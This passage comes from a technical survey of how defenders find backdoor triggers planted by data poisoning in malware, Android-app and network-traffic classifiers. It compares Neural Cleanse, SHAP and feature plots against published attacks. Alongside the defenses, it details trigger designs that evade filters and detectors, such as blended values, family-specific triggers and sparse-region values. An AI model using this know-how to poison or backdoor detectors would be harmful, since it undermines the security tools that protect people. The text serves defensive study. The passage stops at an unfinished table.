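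The smallest forcing pattern has five features and the trigger has ten, which fits Neural Cleanse's assumption that the pattern is no larger than the trigger. But the method also assumes that an uninfected label needs a much larger pattern, which isn't true here. An attacker can make this failure more likely by using more features. To cancel a score of s, t planted features need an average weight of only −s/t, so the features in a larger trigger can have weaker weights.

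Pleiter and colleagues found that, in a clean model trained on a table of loan records, setting the loan's sub-grade to a certain value put more than 90% of predictions in one class. They concluded that a search would probably pick this natural feature over a planted trigger of two features, because it needed a smaller change.

A possible remedy is to suppress each class's natural features. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) does this because a clean class with strong features of its own can look as suspicious as the target class. Suppressing them sharply lowers a clean class's score, while the target class keeps the part of its score that comes from the trigger.

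The same idea works in the example. If the search may not use the five natural features, the only pattern that flips the backdoored model is the full set of ten planted ones, and nothing flips the clean model. But the defender has to know which features are ordinary. An attacker who builds the trigger from features common in benign files could get the trigger suppressed along with the ordinary features.

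Comparing the suspect model with a clean reference model is even more direct. Subtracting the clean model's weights from the suspect model's gives −0.6 for each planted feature and 0 for each natural one, so the trigger is obvious. Real models also differ for reasons unrelated to backdoors, such as training on newer files. A shift of 0.6 stands out if ordinary weights move by 0.05 between training runs, but not if they move by 0.5.

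The transferability test can fail on this example too. In a linear model with continuous features, the smallest change that flips a file with a score of s lowers the score by just over s. The same change flips files with lower scores but not files with higher scores. Transfer therefore works in only one direction for each pair of files, and ET is about ½.

Because a feature must be added whole, the smallest pattern that flips a file can lower its score by more than necessary. The five natural features together lower a score by 7.5, so they are the smallest flipping pattern for a file that scores 6.8 and also for one that scores 7.2. The pattern found for either file therefore flips the other, even in a clean model. If most of the malware a defender tests is like this, ET will be close to 1 and the test will wrongly flag the model as backdoored.

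### Weak features that work only together

A linear model can only add up weights, but a neural network or a decision tree can learn a rule that applies only when several features are present together. Suppose the ten planted features lower the score by 7.0 when all are present but have no effect if any one is missing. A single decision tree can learn this rule only if it is at least ten levels deep, because each level tests one feature.

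Adding one of the ten features to a clean malicious file now has no effect, and gradients don't help either. If each feature has a value x between 0 and 1, a smooth version of the rule is −7·x₁·x₂·…·x₁₀. The gradient for x₁ is −7 times the product of the other nine values, which is zero if any of those nine features is absent.

A search with a fractional mask gets a faint signal. With all ten mask values at 0.5, the gradient for each planted feature is −7 × 0.5⁹, or about −0.014. The gradient for a natural feature with a weight of −1.5 is about 110 times as large. At mask values of 0.9, the gradient for each planted feature reaches about −2.7, so the signal becomes strong only once the search has nearly found the trigger. Other versions of the rule, such as a neuron that stays at zero until its ten inputs add up to more than 9, give no signal at all until then.

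Image backdoors tend to be easier to find because they also respond to imperfect copies of the trigger. In *Gradient Shaping* (2023), Zhu, Tang and colleagues showed that gradient-based searches depend on this tolerance, and that attackers can reduce it by adding correctly labeled training images with slightly altered triggers.

Shapley values, which SHAP calculates, treat such a rule very differently. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, give the formula for the value of feature i:

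φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't contain i. M is the total number of features, and f(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The formula is equivalent to revealing the features one at a time, measuring how much the expected output changes when i is revealed, and averaging that change over every possible order.

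Lundberg and colleagues illustrate it with a model that predicts a disease risk of 80 for people who have both a fever and a cough. The average risk is 20, so the two symptoms together account for the other 60 points. If fever is added first, it raises the expected risk from 20 to 40, and cough then raises it to 80. In the opposite order, cough gets 20 points and fever gets 40. Averaging over the two orders gives each symptom 30 points.

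Some older methods for decision trees assign credit by following only the order in which the tree tests the features. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) shows that these methods give much less credit to features near the root. For a ten-feature rule whose features are each present half the time, the first feature tested would get about a thousandth of the effect and the last would get half.

With Shapley values, a feature of the ten-part trigger gets credit only in orders where it comes last of the ten. That happens in a tenth of all orders, so each feature gets a tenth of −7.0, which is −0.7. This is the same value that each planted feature has in the additive example. The attributions look identical although the two backdoors work differently. (Both results assume that ordinary files almost never contain the planted features.)

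SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg and colleagues introduce in the same paper, can distinguish the two cases. They measure how much the effect of one feature depends on whether another is present. They are zero in the additive case. In the all-or-nothing case, the value for each pair of planted features is a ninth of the effect, or −0.78, because the pair interacts only when the other eight all come before it.

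| Test of a planted feature | Additive trigger | All-or-nothing trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient on a clean malicious file | −0.7 | 0 |
| Add the feature to a clean malicious file | score falls by 0.7 | no change |
| Remove the feature from a file with the trigger | score rises by 0.7 | score rises by 7.0 |
| Shapley value in a file with the trigger | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Interaction with another planted feature | 0 | −0.78 |

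A defender who has a file with the trigger therefore has a good chance of finding it by removing the file's features one by one, which makes the all-or-nothing trigger even easier to see than the additive one. On clean files, gradients and single-feature changes reveal nothing about the all-or-nothing trigger. Comparing the results with those of a clean reference model doesn't help, because both models respond to such changes in the same way.

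Trying combinations quickly becomes impractical. With 10,000 features, the size of the Android classifier that Yang and colleagues used, there are 10,000 single features to try but

10,000 × 9,999 × 9,998 / 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹¹

sets of three. At a million tests per second, trying all of these on one file would take almost two days, and would find only triggers of up to three features. There are about 2.7 × 10³³ sets of ten.

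Real backdoors may fall between the two extremes. When Pleiter and colleagues planted a two-feature trigger in tabular data, changing only one feature sometimes failed to activate the backdoor fully. A partial response can guide a search for the trigger, though the signal may be weaker than that of a natural feature.

### When functional constraints help the search

An attacker can use only trigger patterns that can occur in a working program or connection. A defender who knew which patterns those were could skip all the others when searching for the trigger. The problem-space framework of Pierazzi and colleagues helps show when skipping them is safe, although they wrote it for attackers who modify a file to evade a clean classifier.

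The framework has two sets of constraints. Γ contains the requirements on the real object, for example, that malware must still work and look plausible. Ω contains only the limits that can be expressed as rules on the feature vector, such as "this call can be added but not removed". Ω is looser because no simple rule about feature values guarantees that a program runs.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack on a file can exist only if some change within Ω flips the file's label, so an exhaustive search of Ω that finds no such change rules out an attack. Finding such a change guarantees a real attack only if the attacker can produce every change that Ω allows, which is roughly true of pixels in an image but not of features in a program.

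They add that if an attacker can freely control only some features, it is reasonable to search only those. This is good advice for an attacker, who needs just one pattern that works, but a defender is looking for the particular pattern someone else chose, which may use features the defender left out.

Narrowing the search to the right features can greatly reduce the number of sets to consider. Yang and colleagues found usable code for 2,171 of their 10,000 features. Considering only these reduces the number of three-feature sets from 1.7 × 10¹¹ to 1.7 × 10⁹. For the 17 EMBER features that Severi and colleagues' tool could reliably set, there are only 680 sets of three and 131,072 sets of any size, though each feature can take many values.

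The restriction can also remove natural features that hide a trigger. Suppose three of the five natural features would break the malware in the earlier example, where the file has a score of 6.8. The two that remain lower the score by 3.0. In the backdoored model, the smallest flipping pattern is now these two plus six planted features, which together lower the score by 7.2. In the clean model, the two natural and all ten planted features lower it by only 4.0, so nothing flips the label. The models now give different results, and most of the pattern belongs to the trigger. Any six of the planted features would work, so the defender would have to repeat the search to find the rest.

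If the defender also wrongly decides that malware can't contain five of the planted features, the strongest remaining pattern lowers the score by 3.0 + 3.5 = 6.5, leaving it at 0.3. The search finds no trigger and the model looks clean, but the attacker's ten features still work. If the backdoor needs all ten features at once, wrongly ruling out even one hides it.

This kind of mistake is easy to make, because what is feasible depends on the available tools. Pierazzi and colleagues' software could extract code for only two types of Android feature. Yang and colleagues extended it to cover permissions, API calls (calls to functions that Android provides for apps) and several others. They attribute some of the remaining gaps to a code-analysis library and think more engineering could fill them. A defender who assumed that all attackers shared the first tool's limits would have left out features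 that the second tool could set. It is safer to exclude only what the file format makes impossible, and then check whether each pattern the search finds could exist in a real file.

Even a correct list of feasible features won't remove every natural pattern. Pierazzi and colleagues copied code from benign apps into malware to get it past DREBIN's classifier, which they had not poisoned. This worked on every malicious app the classifier had originally caught, except those on which their editing software failed. A clean model can therefore have many feasible patterns that make it classify malware as benign, although no single pattern was shown to work for all malware, because they chose the additions separately for each app.

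The code that inserts a trigger into a real app can also add other features, known as side-effect features. One trigger from Yang and colleagues grew from 23 features to 53 this way. The poisoned training apps contain these extra features, so the classifier may learn them as part of the trigger. A search could then correctly return features that the attacker never meant to use.

Pierazzi and colleagues estimated side effects by inserting each piece of code into a nearly empty app, and discarded pieces whose side effects made the result look more malicious overall. A defender can test a reconstructed trigger in a similar way. Since side effects vary between apps, it is best to build the trigger into several real ones and recompute their features. In the additive example, side effects that add 0.1 to the score for each planted feature would raise the final score from −0.2 to 0.8, so the trigger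 would fail in a real file despite working in the original calculation.

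## What planted triggers look like in malware and traffic classifiers

Whether a search can find a trigger depends on what the trigger looks like. Attack studies are the best evidence because the researchers know exactly which features and values they planted. But the researchers attacked their own models, so their results show what can work, and criminals may do something different.

### Triggers made of influential features

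Severi and colleagues chose their triggers with SHAP, adding up each feature's SHAP values over a whole dataset to estimate how much the feature influenced the classifier. They then compared three kinds of values for the influential features. Rare values occur in very few files. Neutral values are fairly common but push the classifier only weakly toward either label. Blended values are typical of benign files and occur together in real ones.

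| Classifier | Trigger features | Poisoned share of training set | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER, decision trees | 8 | 0.25% | 69% |
| EMBER, decision trees | 8 | 1% | 97% |
| EMBER, decision trees | 16 | 0.25% | 98% |
| EMBER, neural network | 16 | 1% | 63% |
| EMBER, neural network | 128 | 1% | 98% |
| PDF files, decision trees | 30 | 1.5% | 79% |
| Android apps, linear model | 30 | 2% | 57% |

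The EMBER triggers in this table have neutral values and could use any of the 2,351 features. The PDF and Android triggers have blended values and use only features that the researchers could change in a real file. In the Android apps, these features were permissions and hardware requirements.

For the neural network, the size of the trigger mattered more than the number of poisoned files. With a 16-feature trigger, the success rate fell from 79% to 46% as the number of poisoned files rose from 3,000 to 12,000. A strong backdoor therefore may not need much poisoned data.

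The attack weakened considerably when Severi and colleagues used only the 17 EMBER features that their tool could set. A trigger with neutral values then succeeded 44% of the time against the decision trees at 1% poisoning. One 17-feature trigger specified 279 web addresses, 41 writable sections and an operating-system version of 38,078, which is normally 10 or lower. A defender would need to recover these values as well as the feature names.

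That trigger also specified an exact file size, which ruled out any file that was already larger. Of 100 malicious files, 93 behaved maliciously in an isolated test environment before the researchers added the trigger, and only 47 did afterward. An attacker can choose files that suit the trigger, but a trigger that works on every feature vector may still not work in every real program.

### Rare values, common values and filtering

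A trigger's values also affect how easily a defender can find the poisoned files in a training set. Severi and colleagues tested three filters on sets with 6,000 poisoned files whose triggers were made from the 17 settable features. Each filter used only the 32 most influential features.

The most successful filter was isolation forest, which looks for samples that random splits quickly separate from the rest. When the trigger had rare or neutral values, it caught all 6,000 poisoned files, along with 11,000 to 15,000 clean ones. After the researchers removed these files and retrained the classifiers, they detected more than 99% of triggered malware. But when the trigger had blended values, isolation forest caught only 204 of the 6,000 poisoned files in the decision tree test and 175 in the neural network test. A clustering method caught about 1,600 of the poisoned files but also discarded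 more than 115,000 clean ones.

Neutral values are easy to filter out because almost no real file has all of them, even though each one is fairly common. Once the pattern included three or four features, no clean file matched it. But blended patterns of up to 32 features still matched hundreds or thousands of clean files.

The good results also depended on feature selection. Isolation forest caught only about 1% of the poisoned files when run on all the EMBER features.

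Blended values had a drawback for the attacker, since they succeeded only 17% of the time against the decision trees, compared with 44% for neutral values. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) examined this trade-off in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*. They kept the same 17 features, poisoned 1% of the training set and changed only the trigger's values. They also compared poisoning random benign files with poisoning those that resemble malware. The last column shows how many of the malware-like poisoned files the isolation forest caught.

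| Trigger values | Success, random files | Success, malware-like files | Poisoned files caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 78% | 98% | 100% |
| Neutral | 70% | 99% | 99.7% |
| High (95th percentile) | 46% | 94% | 6% |
| Blended | 47% | 87% | 0% |
| Typical benign pattern | 6% | 43% | 0% |

An attacker who poisoned random files had to choose between a strong trigger and a well-hidden one, but with malware-like files, the blended trigger was nearly as strong as the rare one and the filter caught none of the poisoned files. The choice of files mattered even more on the newer EMBER2024 data, where the rare trigger succeeded 16% of the time with random files and 99% with malware-like ones. Utomo and colleagues tested only feature vectors and didn't build working programs, so these results may overstate what an attacker could achieve with real files.

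Blended triggers can also work on models that nobody has poisoned. In *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) reproduced them on clean neural networks, where a 16-feature trigger made the EMBER network label 81% of malware benign and a 32-feature trigger did the same to 99% of Android malware. These patterns are largely natural triggers that an attacker has exploited. A search could therefore find the attacker's actual pattern without proving that the model was backdoored.

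### Triggers in nearly empty regions

The triggers that Tian and colleagues designed themselves had no effect on the clean EMBER network. They rely on sparsity, meaning that most of the feature space contains almost no data. An EMBER feature like the number of web addresses can have a huge range, but most files fall in a small part of it. The researchers chose features on which most files are alike and set them to values that hardly any file has. A network can learn to treat such values as benign without changing its decisions on ordinary files.

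They also poisoned benign files that were unlike most others of their class, so the network had little besides the trigger to associate with the "benign" label. With 30 poisoned files, or 0.01% of the benign training files, a four-feature trigger succeeded 99.8% of the time. With a 16-feature trigger, a single poisoned file gave a 100% success rate.

Android features are binary, so attackers have no extreme values to exploit, and small triggers were weaker. With ten poisoned apps, a four-feature trigger succeeded 47% of the time and a 32-feature trigger 99.5% of the time. An attacker with few poisoned samples can therefore compensate by using a larger trigger.

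The functional constraint made little difference here. Tian and colleagues found 16 EMBER features that they could control in real Windows files, and a trigger built from them succeeded more than 99.9% of the time with 30 poisoned files. Its values included 7,137 web addresses and a file date in 2049, which someone who knew to look would notice. The Android trigger consisted of 16 component names, such as those of app screens and background services. Many look like traces of ordinary third-party software. The attack was much less effective against decision trees than against neural networks.

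Isolation forest detected none of the 30 poisoned Windows files and none of 100 poisoned Android apps. Neural Cleanse returned 37 features for the EMBER network and four for the Android network, and none of them belonged to the 16-feature triggers. In the Android network, the search found a pattern smaller than the trigger, so even a correct search for the smallest pattern would have missed the trigger. In the EMBER network, it found a pattern more than twice the trigger's size, so it failed to find the smallest pattern.

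Tian and colleagues then reduced the sparsity by merging rare EMBER values with neighboring ones and dropping Android features that few apps have. This barely affected accuracy on clean files, which was still 99.2% for EMBER, but the EMBER attack with 2,000 poisoned files now succeeded only 59% of the time. Neural Cleanse improved, finding six of the 16 trigger features in the EMBER network, plus three wrong ones, and five in the Android network, plus two wrong ones.

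The recovered features included less than half of the trigger, but they were still useful for repair. The researchers added them to malware, labeled it correctly and retrained both networks, which then detected about 97% of malware with the real trigger. Retraining the EMBER network without the recovered features didn't remove the backdoor.

### Byte strings and patterns inside the model

A trigger for a raw-byte classifier can be a fixed pattern, like the patch used to backdoor an image classifier. D’Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues (2023), in *Lookin’ Out My Backdoor! Investigating Backdooring Attacks Against DL-driven Malware Detectors*, first tried a fixed string of random bytes. This worked well only when the attacker could falsify labels. When malware containing the trigger and labeled "benign" made up 30% of the training data, a 175-byte string got 91% of malware past MalConv.

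With correct labels and the same poisoning rate, even a 2,000-byte string got only 8.5% of malware past MalConv, compared with 4% after an update without any poison. A second network, AvastNet, was more vulnerable and missed 39% at a poisoning rate of 5%. Retraining on a small clean dataset removed the fixed-string backdoors.

MalConv has many internal detectors that each respond to certain byte sequences, and it keeps only each detector's strongest response across the whole file. D'Onghia and colleagues suspect that this step discards the weak responses to an arbitrary trigger string, so they tried a second kind of trigger, defined as unusually high responses from a few detectors. A different byte sequence can produce these responses in each file, and in principle as many as 256⁵⁰⁰ sequences might do so.

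With 13 detectors and 32 correctly labeled poisoned files, MalConv missed all 4,000 triggered malware files. The attack required exact knowledge of the model's weights. Attackers who knew only the model's design succeeded 32% of the time with a 9% poisoning rate, and those who also had a fifth of the original training data succeeded 38% of the time with a 3% rate.

The poisoned files share a set of activations, but a defender who compares them byte by byte may find nothing in common. FeatureRE looks for this kind of regularity in image classifiers. D'Onghia and colleagues argue that no defender can reconstruct the trigger because the attacker picks the detectors at random, but they didn't test any reconstruction method.

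They did test two other defenses. STRIP mixes a suspicious input with clean ones and checks whether the classifier's answer stays the same, as it should if the input contains a trigger. STRIP only partly separated triggered files from clean ones. MNTD trains a second classifier to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, and its results were close to chance. The researchers suggest that both might work better if they examined internal responses instead of bytes.

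### Backdoors for a single malware family

In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang and colleagues designed a selective backdoor, because a malware author has little reason to protect anyone else's malware. If m is the trigger, the backdoored model labels x + m benign when x belongs to the attacker's malware family, but malicious when x is any other malware. The model has to learn the combination of the trigger and the features that members of the family share, but the attacker never needs to identify those features.

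Yang and colleagues tested ten Android families and poisoned only 0.1% of the training set. The triggers had 17 to 47 features, out of 10,000 that the classifier read. Here are four examples:

| Target family | Trigger features | Success on the family | Success on other malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadbolt | 18 | 93% | 9% |
| Mobisec | 20 | 98% | 23% |
| Cussul | 23 | 92% | 66% |
| Airpush | 47 | 74% | 12% |

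The backdoor for Cussul was much less selective because that family closely resembles other malware. These triggers are also large relative to the apps. The average app in the dataset had about 50 features, so the Airpush trigger could nearly double that.

A selective trigger is hard to find by searching for a single pattern that works on nearly all inputs. Mobisec makes up only 48 of the 14,775 malware samples, and its trigger works on about 24% of all malware. Neural Cleanse searches for patterns that work on more than 99% of inputs, and the patterns it found were about the same size in backdoored and clean models. A defender could search each family separately, but the dataset has 400 families. Yang and colleagues add that an attacker could split a family into smaller groups and use a different backdoor for each.

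A universal backdoor, planted for comparison, used 10 to 20 features common in benign apps and succeeded on 99.98% of malware. MNTD detected the universal backdoor with an AUC of 0.96, but its AUC for the selective backdoors was at most 0.56.

Selectivity may not explain all of this difference. The researchers trained MNTD for the universal backdoor with practice triggers from the same group of common benign features as the real trigger. For the selective backdoors, the practice triggers could use any of the 10,000 features, which made the task harder. Tian and colleagues' Android backdoor was universal, yet MNTD had an AUC of only 0.53 against it, which they attribute to the large number of features an attacker could choose from.

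Yang and colleagues built triggers into working apps by copying code from benign apps, which also added unintended features. Their supplement gives an example for the Mobisec malware family. The intended trigger had seven features: an app screen, three web addresses and three system calls. The copied code added 24 side-effect features, three of them from the screen alone, for a total of 31. In the realized attack on Mobisec, a 31-feature trigger succeeded on 93% of the family and 13% of other malware.

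More than three quarters of the features in that trigger were therefore by-products. They make the attacker's intended pattern harder to recover, but they could help a defender who has the training set. Because the poisoned apps all contain the same inserted code, they share a large group of features that may rarely occur together elsewhere.

Selective triggers for Windows files varied much more in size, from three features to 381 in tests on ten malware families. Part of this variation came from the attack's settings. A heavier penalty on size shrank the trigger for the Mydoom family from 281 features to 11. Its success rate fell from 96% to 84% on Mydoom files and from 83% to 40% on other malware. These Windows tests changed only feature vectors, so they don't show which triggers could exist in working files.

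### Triggers in network traffic

*Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023) extended clean-label backdoors to traffic classifiers. Its triggers change the aggregated statistics of a flow instead of the contents of individual packets. The attacks worked at low poisoning rates on several datasets, including some for detecting malware traffic and some for identifying applications. They also worked across different model types and flow representations.

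A trigger in a flow record may not be visible in any single packet, because the record summarizes many packets. Flow records are also harder to search than Android features, which are all binary, because the search would have to combine different kinds of fields, such as numbers and categories, in one pattern.

### How these triggers compare with image patches

Most of these triggers meet at least some of the assumptions of image methods. The four-feature EMBER triggers from Tian and colleagues and the universal Android trigger from Yang and colleagues are small and work on almost any malware. The eight-feature EMBER triggers from Severi and colleagues nearly fit that description. Only the fixed byte string is compact like an image patch, and MalConv barely learned it unless the attacker could falsify labels.

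| Trigger | Size | Same pattern in every file? | Works on all kinds of malware? | Compact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch that image methods assume | Small part of the image | Yes | Yes (all images) | Yes |
| Severi and colleagues | 4–128 EMBER features; 30 for PDFs and apps | Yes | Yes, with varying success | No |
| Utomo and colleagues | 17 or 19 EMBER features | Yes | Yes, with varying success | No |
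| Tian and colleagues | 4–32 features | Yes | Yes | No |
| D’Onghia and colleagues, fixed string | 75–2,000 bytes | Yes | Yes, but weak with correct labels | Yes |
| D’Onghia and colleagues, internal pattern | 7–13 internal features | No, the bytes vary | Yes, if the attacker knows the weights | No |
| Yang and colleagues, universal | 10–20 features | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yang and colleagues, selective | 17–47 Android features; 3–381 for Windows files | Yes | No, mainly one family | No |

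## Saliency and feature plots tested on backdoored security models

Researchers have used saliency and feature plots to find triggers in backdoored traffic classifiers, but only when the trigger used one or two flow features that looked odd to an expert. There is much less evidence for classifiers of apps and program files.

### A backdoor in the time-to-live field

Every internet packet carries a time-to-live (TTL) number, which each router lowers by one so that packets can't circulate forever. In *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019) used this number to plant a backdoor in traffic classifiers. They imagined a security company selling a trained model with a hidden way to evade it.

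They trained a neural network and a random forest (100 decision trees whose predictions are combined) on each of two public datasets, UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS-2017. Each contains more than 2 million flows of normal and attack traffic. The models read flow statistics such as duration, packet lengths and inter-arrival times, along with several statistics of the TTL values.

The attacker adds the trigger by changing the TTL of a flow's first packet by one. All packets in a normal flow should have the same TTL, so the standard deviation of the TTL should be zero. It was above zero in only 7 flows in UNSW-NB15 and 965 in CIC-IDS-2017. The backdoored models learned to classify flows with a varying TTL as harmless. The backdoor worked at least 99.8% of the time in all four models, and their overall accuracy was between 98.9% and 99.8%.

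This one edit produces different numbers in different flows. In a flow of n packets, the standard deviation becomes √(n − 1)/n, which is 0.30 for 10 packets and about 0.10 for 100. The mean moves by 1/n, and either the minimum or the maximum moves by one. The trigger therefore appears in the flow record as a range of small values spread over several linked features.

### Plotting the influence of one feature

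Bachl and colleagues looked for the backdoor with two kinds of plot. A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output depends on one feature. To draw it, the analyst sets that feature to a value w in every flow of a dataset, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values of w. For feature i of a model f, the curve is

PDP_i(w) = E[f(X₁, …, Xᵢ₋₁, w, Xᵢ₊₁, …, Xₙ)]

where E is the average over the flows. In this study an output of 1 meant "attack", so a dip in the curve marks values that make the model more likely to call a flow harmless.

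Changing one feature alone often creates impossible rows. For example, a flow whose minimum and maximum TTL are both 64 can't have a TTL standard deviation of 0.3. The training data contained no such rows, so the model's predictions on them may be uninformative.

Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots try to avoid this problem. At each value w, the analyst uses only flows whose feature is already close to w and measures how the output responds to a slight change. Adding up these responses from left to right gives the curve. Its slope is

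d/dw ALE_i(w) = E[∂f/∂Xᵢ | Xᵢ = w]

Bachl and colleagues averaged over the ten flows closest to each value, and shifted each curve so that its mean was zero.

ALE plots stay close to real data, which is a drawback for finding a trigger because a rare trigger value may have almost no clean flows near it. In UNSW-NB15, only seven flows had a varying TTL, so any group of ten must include at least three in which the TTL never varied. A partial dependence plot can put the trigger value into any flow, so it may reveal a backdoor that an ALE plot of clean data would miss.

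### A notch and a false lead

In the partial dependence plot for the neural network trained on CIC-IDS-2017, the model's output dropped sharply toward "harmless" at certain low values of the TTL's standard deviation. An expert would expect this feature to have almost no influence because it is nearly always zero in normal traffic, so Bachl and colleagues concluded that an analyst could assume a backdoor.

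Mean TTL also looked suspicious, because both models trained on CIC-IDS-2017 clearly depended on it even though it makes little sense as a way to recognize attacks. The dependence came from how the data was collected rather than from a backdoor. Attack and normal traffic had different TTL values, and the models learned the difference.

The plots alone don't distinguish these two cases. An analyst has to know how TTL behaves in real networks to find either curve strange, and something about the dataset to explain the second one. Bachl and colleagues also drew the plots for clean models, but point out that a real analyst wouldn't have those. Natural sensitivities like this are common. *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) searched a single flow classifier feature by feature, and the poisoned feature ranked only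 21st.

If the goal is only to make the model safer, misidentifying the cause of a pattern may not matter, because an attacker can exploit the pattern either way. Bachl and colleagues recommend checking models for questionable decisions and leaving out unnecessary features. Their backdoor would have been impossible without the TTL statistics.

Removing the backdoor from a finished model was harder. Deleting rarely used neurons didn't remove it from the neural networks, and further training on clean data took more effort than training a new model. Bachl and colleagues also deleted branches of the random forests that clean data rarely reached. This nearly eliminated the backdoor for UNSW-NB15 but left it working about 30% of the time for CIC-IDS-2017, where more of the normal flows had a varying TTL.

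### Triggers that a one-feature plot can hide

The notch was visible because changing one feature was enough to activate the backdoor. Suppose instead that a backdoor needs two unusual values together, and only 1% of flows already have the second one. Setting the first value in every flow then activates the backdoor in 1% of them, so the curve falls by at most 0.01. The analyst could plot pairs of features, but a classifier with 121 features has 7,260 pairs.

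Averaging over all flows can hide a backdoor. If 3% of flows are attacks and the model classifies every flow correctly, the average output is about 0.03, and even a perfect backdoor can't lower it by more than that. Plotting only the attack flows avoids this. The plot must also extend beyond the normal range of values, or it will miss triggers such as the 7,137 web addresses used by Tian and colleagues.

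Feature plots show even less for yes/no features. The curve for an Android permission has only two points, so it can't have a notch, and a permission that lowers the malware score isn't unusual. With hashed EMBER features, an expert can't easily judge what the curve should look like, because one bin can represent many unrelated function names.

A feature's overall importance isn't a reliable clue that it belongs to a backdoor trigger. Utomo and colleagues built their triggers from features that already had large SHAP values in a clean model, so those features would rank high even without poisoning.

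### Attribution on triggered flows

Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) tested attribution most directly in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*. They planted TTL backdoors in neural networks with 121 input features from NetFlow records. The trigger was in 1% of the data, and they relabeled malicious flows that carried it as "benign".

The attribution method works for networks built from piecewise linear units. For a given input x, such a network computes its score as a weighted sum of the features. The weight of feature j, βⱼ, is the gradient of the score with respect to that feature, and the feature's contribution is βⱼxⱼ. The weights can differ between flows because different flows can activate different neurons.

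The researchers calculated these contributions for every flow the model classified as benign, then clustered flows with similar contributions. They treated the largest group as normal and checked which features' average contributions differed most in the other group. If a backdoor makes the model rely on the same few features each time, the triggered flows should end up in the same group.

| | One-feature trigger | Two-feature trigger |
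|---|---|---|
| Trigger values | maximum TTL 66 | maximum TTL 66, minimum TTL 61 |
| Features that differed most | maximum TTL | maximum and minimum TTL |
| Triggered flows in the smaller group | 3,233 of 3,236 | 3,143 of 3,573 |
| Malicious flows detected, no trigger | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| Malicious flows detected, trigger added | 5.2% | 0% |
| Same, after repair | 90.9% | 90.5% |

The method ranked every trigger feature at the top in both experiments, and the smaller group contained only triggered flows. Høyheim and colleagues then repaired the models by deleting connections from the trigger features to the first layer of neurons, without retraining.

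These triggers were easy to detect, though. The maximum TTL in the original data was always between 62 and 64, so counting the values would have exposed the 66s without attribution. Pleiter and colleagues distinguish such out-of-bounds triggers from in-bounds ones, which use values already present in the data, such as a feature's mean or most common value. Høyheim and colleagues tested only out-of-bounds triggers. The contributions of the trigger features also stood out less when the trigger used two features, and the researchers suggest the method may be weaker against larger triggers.

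The method also needs data that contains the trigger, which a company that downloads a finished model may not have. The method can't distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting, so an expert still has to judge whether the model has a legitimate reason to rely on a feature.

### Missing tests on apps and program files

A literature search found no comparable test on ordinary backdoors in Android apps or program files. It also found no study that measured, across many backdoored security models, the share of true trigger features recovered by an attribution method such as SHAP, LIME or integrated gradients. LIME alters an input many times and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one.

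The closest thing to a recovery score comes from traffic classifiers without backdoors. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, altered flows to fool a neural network and checked whether the features LIME and SHAP ranked highest were ones the attack had changed. The average overlap for the top three features over four datasets was 0.20 for LIME and zero for SHAP. It rose to 0.38 and 0.12 when both methods had to follow rules about valid flows.

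Those scores are low, but they may underestimate how well attribution would do on a backdoor, because a poisoned model has learned to respond to its trigger, whereas these attacks exploited weaknesses the model already had. The choice of method also matters. On one dataset, the LIME and SHAP feature rankings for the same network had a correlation of −0.14, so an analyst could get two quite different lists of suspicious features.

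SHAP has a further problem with program files, whose features depend heavily on one another. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) analyzes SHAP's two main versions, which differ in how they fill in features whose values haven't been revealed yet. Interventional SHAP takes the values from other files, which can create combinations that no real program has. Conditional SHAP uses only values that fit the features already revealed, but it can assign importance to features the model doesn't use.

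Suppose a model uses one feature, and any one of m − 1 other features determines its value. Knowing any of these m features then determines the model's output, so revealing the rest changes nothing. Each feature comes first in 1/m of all possible orders, so each gets 1/m of the credit. Mohseni and colleagues added redundant features to EMBER data without changing the classifiers, and credit moved away from the features the classifiers used almost exactly as this formula predicts.

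They didn't test backdoors, but the result matters for triggers with many side-effect features. One of the Android triggers described earlier had 31 features, 24 of them by-products of the inserted code. Suppose those 31 features nearly always appear together in the analyst's data, and the trigger lowers the malware score by 6.2. Conditional SHAP would then give each feature about −0.2, whether or not the model uses it. An ordinary feature that lowers the score by 0.5 would rank above all of them. An analyst who noticed the 31 equal values could recover the full set of inserted features, but wouldn't know which of them activate the backdoor.

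Heat maps of bytes are poor at locating small triggers. *Through the Static* (2025) used heat maps with a 7×7 grid to study classifiers that read malware as images. The maps highlighted consistent regions for some malware families but had no clear hotspot for others. If such an image represents a file of 1 million bytes, each cell covers about 20,000 bytes, so a 175-byte trigger like the one D'Onghia and colleagues tested would fill less than 1% of a cell.

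### Copying features instead of pasting regions

SentiNet tests a suspicious image region by pasting it onto clean images. Most security features have no spatial arrangement and so no regions to paste, but an analyst can copy the top-ranked features of a suspicious file into known malware and count how many samples the classifier then labels benign. Høyheim and colleagues did a simple version of this by putting the suspected TTL values into other flows. Detection fell sharply, which confirmed the trigger.

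With more features, the analyst must decide how many to copy. Take the earlier invented classifier, which labels scores above 0 as malware. Each natural feature lowers the score by 1.5, and the ten planted ones together lower it by 7.0. A suspicious app has three of the natural features and all ten planted ones. Shapley values rank the natural features first and give each planted one −0.7, even if the trigger works only as a whole. The analyst copies features into a malicious app that has none of them and scores 6.8:

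| Features copied | Score, additive trigger | Score, all-or-nothing trigger |
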